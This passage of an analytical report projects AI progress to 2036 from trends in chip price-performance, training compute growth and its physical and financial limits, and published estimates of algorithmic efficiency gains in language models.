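The term τ comes from new shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. The forecast repeats that error every year, so its variance grows with the square of the horizon. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the two terms are 10 and 20, so the error in the estimated drift contributes twice as much as future shocks. Having to estimate K as well multiplies the mean squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), so the formula works only if m is greater than 3.

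To test the method, Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. At each point in a record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond could account for the excess by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress fell short of the forecasts.

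This result supports extrapolation, because one simple rule described the errors for very different products. The choice of technologies makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Computer hardware, though, has one of the best records in the collection, with 38 years of data on transistors and 37 on DRAM, a common type of memory chip.

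An alternative is to tie cost to the total number of units ever made, a rule known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this rule with a trend over time on past data and finds that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so one is not much of an independent check on the other.

### The ten-year range

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a dollar in December 2036 would buy about 54 times (1.49^10) as much performance as in December 2026. At 36% and 66% a year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, it would buy about 22 and 159 times as much.

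That range is too narrow, because it allows only for uncertainty about the growth rate in the 2023 to 2025 data and assumes that rate will hold until 2036. Farmer and Lafond's formula also allows for future shocks, but three calendar years contain only two yearly changes, too few for the formula to produce a margin of error.

The missing number can be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Growth of 49% is a rate of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a K of about 0.32. This is between the values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38). The table uses 0.32 and a central forecast of 54-fold growth.

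| Yearly changes used to estimate the drift (*m*) | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/m) | 90% range for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33 | 1.6 to 1,800 times |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 to 580 times |
| 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 8 to 380 times |
| Drift known exactly | 10 | 0 | 10 to 290 times |

The range would be wider than 22 to 159 even if the forecaster knew the true drift. With three years of data, the forecast runs from almost no progress to a gain of more than a thousandfold. These ranges leave out the carry-over between years, which would widen them further.

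A forecaster can narrow the range by relying on the longer records, which give a central figure of 16 to 100 times. The lower half of that range seems more likely because the gains from lower precision are nearly used up and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. For the recent series, the choice of dates affects the estimate more than the fitting does. Farmer and Lafond's method of calculating drift, which uses only the first and last quarters, gives growth of 40% a year, or about 30 times by 2036. Extending the 6% annual growth up to mid-2024 would give less than a doubling in ten years, while extending the yearly doubling that followed would give about a thousandfold increase.

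## Projecting how much computing power will be bought

The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown much faster, and Epoch AI estimates the rate at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the growth comes from developers buying or renting more hardware, so a ten-year projection depends more on their budgets than on chip design.

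Extending the trend in training compute would have worked well in 2020 for a forecaster who assumed growth of 4 times a year. Epoch AI calculated that this rate, starting from the 3 × 10^23 FLOP of GPT-3, the largest model at the time, leads to 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google unveiled Gemini Ultra. Its estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. But a forecaster in 2020 would not have known to use a rate of 4. The data from before GPT-3 gave 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 for the largest ones, which lead to 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

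### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run uses more compute if it has more chips, runs longer or has faster chips. Epoch AI has measured how much each contributed to the growth in training compute between 2018 and the mid-2020s.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Part of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 times | About two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | A third |
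| Faster chips | 1.41 times | Just over a quarter |

Multiplying these rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same period is 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since it doesn't know all three quantities for every model. Both figures are below 5 because they use data starting in 2018 and include models other than language models.

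Training runs cannot keep getting longer for another ten years. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. According to *AI in 2030*, reports suggest that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. Going from two months to twelve would multiply training compute by six, but it would take only about four years if runs lengthened at the past rate. If runs stay at their present length, more and faster chips would multiply training compute by only 2.4 a year.

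### Why the present rates cannot last ten years

The cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. If a run costs $1 billion in December 2026 and this growth continues, a frontier run would cost $1 trillion by the middle of 2032. By December 2036 it would cost about $276 trillion, more than twice what the world now produces in a year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects the world's total annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

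Training compute is also growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and if that continues, the total computing power of installed chips will eventually grow at the same rate. If the compute used for a frontier training run grew by a factor of 5 a year, its share of the world's computing power would then double every year. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 100% in 6.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 2). *AI in 2030* put the share at about 2.5% in 2025, in which case it would reach 100% by early 2031.

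Individual companies face the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most probably had less than half. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the chip industry. To keep quadrupling their computing power every year, they would need worldwide spending on AI hardware and data centres to more than double every year.

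### How developers divide their computing power

Developers use computing power to train final models, to run the experiments that come before them, and to serve users. The computing power used for final training runs can therefore grow faster than a developer's total for a while, as the share left for the other two uses shrinks.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. Shifting some of that compute to a final training run would make the next model bigger, but would leave researchers with less for finding better methods.

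It is less clear whether the compute used to serve users (inference) will hold back training. *AI in 2030* argues that it won't, because more training can reduce the inference compute needed for work of the same quality. In its example, a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a tenfold cut in inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Companies that pay for both therefore have a reason to increase them together. The example depends on training and inference compute trading off at the same rate over the whole range.

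High demand in 2026 has cast doubt on that argument. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. When capacity is short, chips reserved for a long training run can't earn money from customers who are already waiting, though a better model may bring in more money later.

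A change in priorities can interrupt the trend, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers first pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict a very large body of text, then refine it in post-training, often by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on expanding post-training on a smaller model.

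According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. If that trend had continued, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 seemed worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

This way of improving models without larger training runs may not last. According to Epoch AI's Top 10 review, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could expand reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their hardware. Even so, a forecaster who judged OpenAI's progress by its largest training run would have missed the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

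### Electricity

The power needed for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.1 each year. *AI in 2030* puts the largest runs of 2025 at over 100 megawatts and projects about 10 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that all the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts.

Epoch AI thinks developers could supply a training run with several gigawatts by 2030, and perhaps 10, by splitting it between sites and adding off-grid solar panels with batteries or gas generators. Another six years of growth at the same rate would take a single run to about 860 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* projects that world electricity demand, excluding AI, will be 26,300 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 3,000 gigawatts, so that run would draw more than a quarter as much power as all other uses combined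 in 2030.

Data centres already under construction give a better idea of what is possible in the next two years. The largest known one, xAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

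If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run will need 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The Wisconsin site could perform that run in about six months, and two such sites working together could do it in three, so the trend could physically continue until the end of 2027.

### Chips and memory

Chip makers can expand quickly when they already have the factories. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the computing power of its shipments doubled in three months. Even so, supply has been tight. Epoch AI says the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first part of 2026.

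New chip factories take much longer to build than new data centres. Memory could also limit production. Manufacturers make it on separate production lines, so expanding processor factories would not help if memory makers failed to keep pace.

### Data

Developers have multiplied the amount of data they use to train language models by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, they would need about 20,000 times as much in 2036 as in 2026. *AI in 2030* estimates that people have written between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of public text, and that training runs could use all of it before 2030. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, but that would cover only a little over two years of growth.

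Models may generate the rest of the data. For example, Epoch AI says that to train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of human-written tokens and generated trillions more from them. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It is uncertain whether generated data helps as much in other fields.

A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, projects that the largest pretraining runs will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, a factor of 3.9 a year. It estimates that the 2028 model will have less than a quarter of the data it needs. A company could still do a bigger run with too little data, but it would get less for its money and so have less reason to pay for the run.

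### Construction time

Larger investments take longer to produce results. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025) estimates how long developers wait at each scale.

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
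| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho argue that investors will want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait slows growth. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the total was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the delays to push that back to about 2035. Their estimate of the delay is rough, because they say that each tenfold expansion adds about a year, but a later passage in their essay implies eight months.

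Companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument also depends on investors waiting for results, which they have not always done in 2026.

### Financing

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. They agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were lending against expected income.

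Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of Anthropic's debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't back. The rate on the $4.5 billion is higher partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in the near term. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to use similar arrangements for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. The Information presents the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, and cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 10-gigawatt run projected for 2030 would need $500 billion of infrastructure. Anthropic's loans are good evidence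 that lenders will finance projects a tenth of that size, but few suppliers could guarantee debts that grew severalfold each year.

### Projecting growth in two phases

A simple way to allow for these limits is to assume that fast growth continues until a certain date, the *reversion date*, after which spending stays flat and only better hardware adds computing power. If the fast phase lasts *k* years out of ten,

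total growth = 5^*k* × 1.49^(10 − *k*)

Four years of fast growth followed by six of slow growth give a total increase of 625 × 10.9, or about 6,800 times. If fivefold yearly growth held for the whole decade, the increase would be 9.8 million times. The last column of the table applies the 3.5-fold yearly rise in costs to a run that costs $1 billion in December 2026.

| Reversion date (December) | Growth in training compute by December 2036 | Cost of the largest run |
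|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 times | $1 billion |
| 2028 | 610 times | $12 billion |
| 2030 | 6,800 times | $150 billion |
| 2032 | 77,000 times | $1.8 trillion |
| 2034 | 870,000 times | $23 trillion |
| 2036 | 9.8 million times | $276 trillion |

Each extra year of fast growth multiplies the final result by about 3.4. The chips cost many times more than a training run, because a run of a few months uses up only a small part of their working life. A developer that spends $150 billion on a run therefore needs access to hardware worth far more than that.

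An abrupt change is unrealistic. In a projection that starts in 2022, Epoch AI blends the two growth rates instead:

growth rate = fast rate^*w* × slow rate^(1 − *w*)

The weight *w* starts at 1 and falls gradually towards 0. Epoch AI set the reversion date at 2030, 2034 or 2040, depending on how quickly hardware improves, and gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. Epoch AI describes the reversion date as the date when *w* reaches one half, but the printed formula gives 0.61 on that date, so the slowdown comes slightly later than described.

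The projection was too low for 2025. Its range for that year's largest training run ended at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used more than three times as much. The projection's median grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year between 2025 and 2030, 2.4 a year in the 2030s and 1.9 a year in the 2040s.

The two-phase method also leaves out a possible middle period, in which training runs stop taking a larger share of the world's chips but chip sales keep growing. If 5-fold growth lasted until 2030, 2.5-fold growth until 2032 and hardware growth from then on, training compute would increase about 19,000 times instead of 6,800. But growth could fall below the hardware rate if investors who lost money on AI cut spending instead of holding it steady.

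### How soon growth might slow

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* makes the case for fast growth in compute until at least 2030. It argues that extrapolation has worked well for a decade and that none of the usual reasons to expect a slowdown is compelling. If AI companies' revenues keep growing at recent rates, they will be large enough by 2030 to justify clusters costing over $100 billion. More efficient algorithms need not reduce spending, since algorithms have kept improving while compute has grown.

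Spending in 2026 supports this view so far. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling every year and OpenAI's was tripling. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, Anthropic's computing power is growing about 6-fold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so its customers are paying for much of the expansion.

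But those growth rates are also the best reason to expect a slowdown soon. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If this quadrupled each year, it would reach about $640 billion in two years, nearly two-thirds of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the large cloud companies that own much of the hardware already spend most of their operating profits on it.

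Growth may also have slowed already. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, calculates that the computing speed of the largest training systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026. For training compute to grow fivefold a year over that period, developers would have had to keep making runs longer or using the chips more efficiently. Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Few developers publish their training compute, so the compute used in the largest runs could be growing less than fivefold a year without outsiders noticing.

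A reversion date before 2028 would probably mean that companies had cancelled or deliberately paused projects they have already announced and partly financed. A date after 2032 would require single training runs costing more than $1.8 trillion, which seems possible only if AI had already made the world economy grow much faster. Dates between 2028 and 2032 give growth of 610 to 77,000 times by December 2036. The lower half of that range seems more likely. Starting from Grok 4, even a 2030 reversion date implies a training run of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, about 30 times what *AI in 2030* projects.

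## Estimating gains in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than chip prices or spending, partly because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for language models range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of human-level AI may have been more than a decade too late because she assumed slower gains.

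### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

The simpler of the two methods in use is to fix a level of performance and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Suppose the level is 60 points on some index, and companies release these five hypothetical models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | New low for 60 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 8 × 10^24 | 61 | Yes, the first to reach 60 |
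| B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^24 | 57 | No, the score is too low |
| C | January 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | 63 | Yes |
| D | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | 70 | No, C used less |
| E | January 2026 | 5 × 10^23 | 62 | Yes |

The compute needed to score 60 points falls 16-fold in two years, or 4-fold per year. Model D is the most capable of the five, but it doesn't affect this estimate, which depends only on the least compute needed to reach a level that an earlier model had already reached.

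With so few data points, one mistake changes the result a lot. If model E really took 10^24 FLOP, the estimated rate falls from 4 to 2.8 times a year. Short gaps between releases can distort the estimate even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times a year. More likely, the two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models.

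In 2020, Hernandez and Brown used this method to measure efficiency gains in image recognition. They found that the computing power needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

### Fitting a formula to compute, date and capability

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. In the same paper that describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues use

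C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their benchmark scale and F is its training compute. The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a training method. The estimate uses three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Without any increase in compute, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the 0.55 units by which the best models improved.

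Fairly small differences in k change the result a lot. The three families have values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which give gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year. With a lower k, the formula attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 (no gain) and 50 times a year.

Using more models doesn't solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models at once, their estimate of the gain fell to 2.7 times a year, but it rose to 20 times when they fitted compute and release date together. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the two causes are hard to separate by regression.

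### The range of estimates

For several years, the standard estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains in language models was about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced this estimate, which covers only pretraining, by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. It implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. An update with newer data gave a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also estimated about threefold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

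Much higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. It applies the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. Each score level gives its own rate, with a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. Its overall estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

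Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, rises 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | Fixed score | 1.7 times |
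| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Statistical model | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Recent language models | Statistical model | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), as a check | Recent language models | Fixed score | 10 times (2 to 400) |
| MIRI (2025) | Language models, 2023 to 2025 | Fixed score | 16 to 60 times |
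| Anson Ho (2026) | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10 times (2 to 50) |

Direct comparisons between old and new models support rapid gains, but not the highest estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU. Anson Ho calculates that this implies efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. He adds that growth by a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

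### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, from frontier progress, which is what better methods add to the most capable models. The fixed-score method measures catch-up progress, but forecasting what the best AI will do in 2036 requires the rate of frontier progress.

Catching up can be much faster because later developers can learn from earlier models. In *distillation*, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. On a chart of the compute needed to reach roughly BERT's level, this looks like a gain of more than 30 times. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

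Anson Ho notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper, but does not let a developer whose largest training run is 10^25 FLOP reach a higher level of capability with another run of that size. Even so, frontier models may benefit somewhat. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models they knew were distilled. Including them lowered the estimate slightly, from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5, so known cases of distillation don't explain the high rate. But companies often don't say how they trained a model, and many now train on text that other models wrote.

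The choice of starting point can also exaggerate catch-up progress. At one score level, MIRI's method gives an estimate of almost 30,000 times a year, because the line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a model in the same range that took much less compute. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers MIRI's weighted average from about 60 to 44 times a year but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the more reliable figure.

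### Laboratories with different software

Whitfill raised a related objection to the 2024 paper, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, but one has worse methods and makes up for them with ten times the compute. Their equal performance makes compute look unimportant, so a regression that ignores the difference in methods will overestimate how much algorithms contributed to progress over time. If the companies with the best methods also have the most compute, the regression will underestimate that contribution.

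Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, accepts that the problem could be serious and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because nobody outside the companies can observe the quality of their software directly.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the measured gains come from better data, not better algorithms. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture of sources and add text that models have generated for particular tasks.

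In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains from newer text and newer training recipes separately. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations from different years, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

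The product of these two gains is 44, but Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That yearly rate is also well below the standard estimate of 3 times a year. They suggest that some improvements help only in larger models, and that other benchmarks would have given different figures.

The share of the gains that comes from data could be smaller at the frontier. A small model benefits a lot from careful filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times.

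If data is the main source of progress, a steady ten-year trend is harder to justify. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed archive. They can also pay people to write new material or have models generate it, but Patel and Han tested neither. According to Anson Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, so these efficiency gains depend on budgets as well as time.

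### Post-training

Most estimates barely cover post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that, on benchmarks such as GPQA, the first reasoning models did as well as ordinary models would with about ten times the pretraining compute. This was a single improvement, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. Reasoning models also need more inference compute, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Anthropic has informally estimated gains from post-training at 3 times a year, without explaining how it got the number.

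Developers can also use post-training to improve their scores on well-known tests, which would make efficiency appear to rise faster than it does. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' results on benchmarks that AI companies report with their results on benchmarks that companies don't report. Models seemed slightly more capable on the reported benchmarks, by 0.12 units, but the difference was not statistically significant.

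### Why falling prices measure something else

The price of using AI models has also fallen quickly. Hans Gundlach of MIT and others found in 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor was about 3 when they looked only at openly available models and allowed for cheaper hardware. OpenAI has called a factor of 40 a year a reasonable estimate, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year for three levels of capability.

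Many of the higher estimates are based on prices per token, but newer models often use far more tokens to answer a question. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. MIRI compares two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen3-30B, released about seven months later. The newer model scores higher and took about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because its answers are much longer.

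Price can also fall while training becomes less efficient. Developers can train a small model on far more data than would minimise training cost, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This uses more training compute to reach the same capability. Patel and Han say that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the amount of data that would minimise training cost.

Inference prices also depend on profit margins, competition and the supply of chips. The rise in chip rents in early 2026, for example, didn't mean that algorithms had become less efficient. Inference prices are useful for forecasting how widely people will use AI, but they can't replace an estimate of training efficiency.

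### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, we should be able to identify the inventions responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify them with *ablation* experiments, which replace individual parts of a small model with older versions and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

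The model was a *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. No single replacement changed efficiency by more than about a factor of two. Moving a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, as did a newer rule for adjusting the model during training. A newer way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, and a change to the function inside each artificial neuron by a factor of 1.17.

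Multiplying the separately measured effects of improvements overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.43 times calculated by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work even worse than it did in a Model T.

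Together, the ablations explained less than a factor of 10. The total rose to about 76 after adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time. A factor of about 290 remained unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to model size. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, with different amounts of compute. A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much, a figure they later revised to 7.9. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer matched an LSTM trained with 26 times as much.

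The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. The revised paper fits these two curves, where L is the loss and C the training compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is not perfectly predictable. For the two losses to be equal, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

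Balancing model size against training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2022, researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used, a result known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it. At 2023 compute budgets, the revised paper credits the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, the new balance with 3.7-fold, and everything else with 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' summary for a 2026 conference gives 6,930 instead. Their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may come mostly from larger amounts of compute rather than from many small inventions.

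### How far the scaling result can be trusted

Anson Ho calculates that extending the first version of the LSTM results to 10^23 FLOP implies an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so this estimate extends the curves to at least a million times more compute, and nobody knows whether they stay straight that far.

Small errors in the slopes also change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

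The basic finding is more certain than the size of the gain. Droppo and Elibol already found in 2021 that, in speech models, Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But other design changes have had little effect on how fast models improve with scale, so the Transformer may be unusual.

Greater scale also can't explain the rapid efficiency gains in catching up, because a developer who reaches an old score with a tenth of the compute is working at a smaller scale. Better data and distillation are more likely explanations. Anson Ho makes a similar point about the frontier, where models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

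### What happens when compute grows more slowly

The usual formula multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two grew independently. If some efficiency gains depend on scale, growth in compute causes part of the growth in efficiency. The table applies the exponent of 0.39 to several rates of compute growth and assumes that nobody invents anything new.

| Growth in training compute per year | Apparent gain in efficiency over LSTMs per year |
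|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 1.9 times |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip sales) | 1.4 times |
| 1.49 times (better hardware only) | 1.2 times |
| None | None |

Even the gains in this table may not help a forecaster in 2026, because developers already use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Scaling laws fitted to Transformers already include their steeper slope, so a forecaster who uses those laws and adds an efficiency trend measured from LSTMs counts the same improvement twice.

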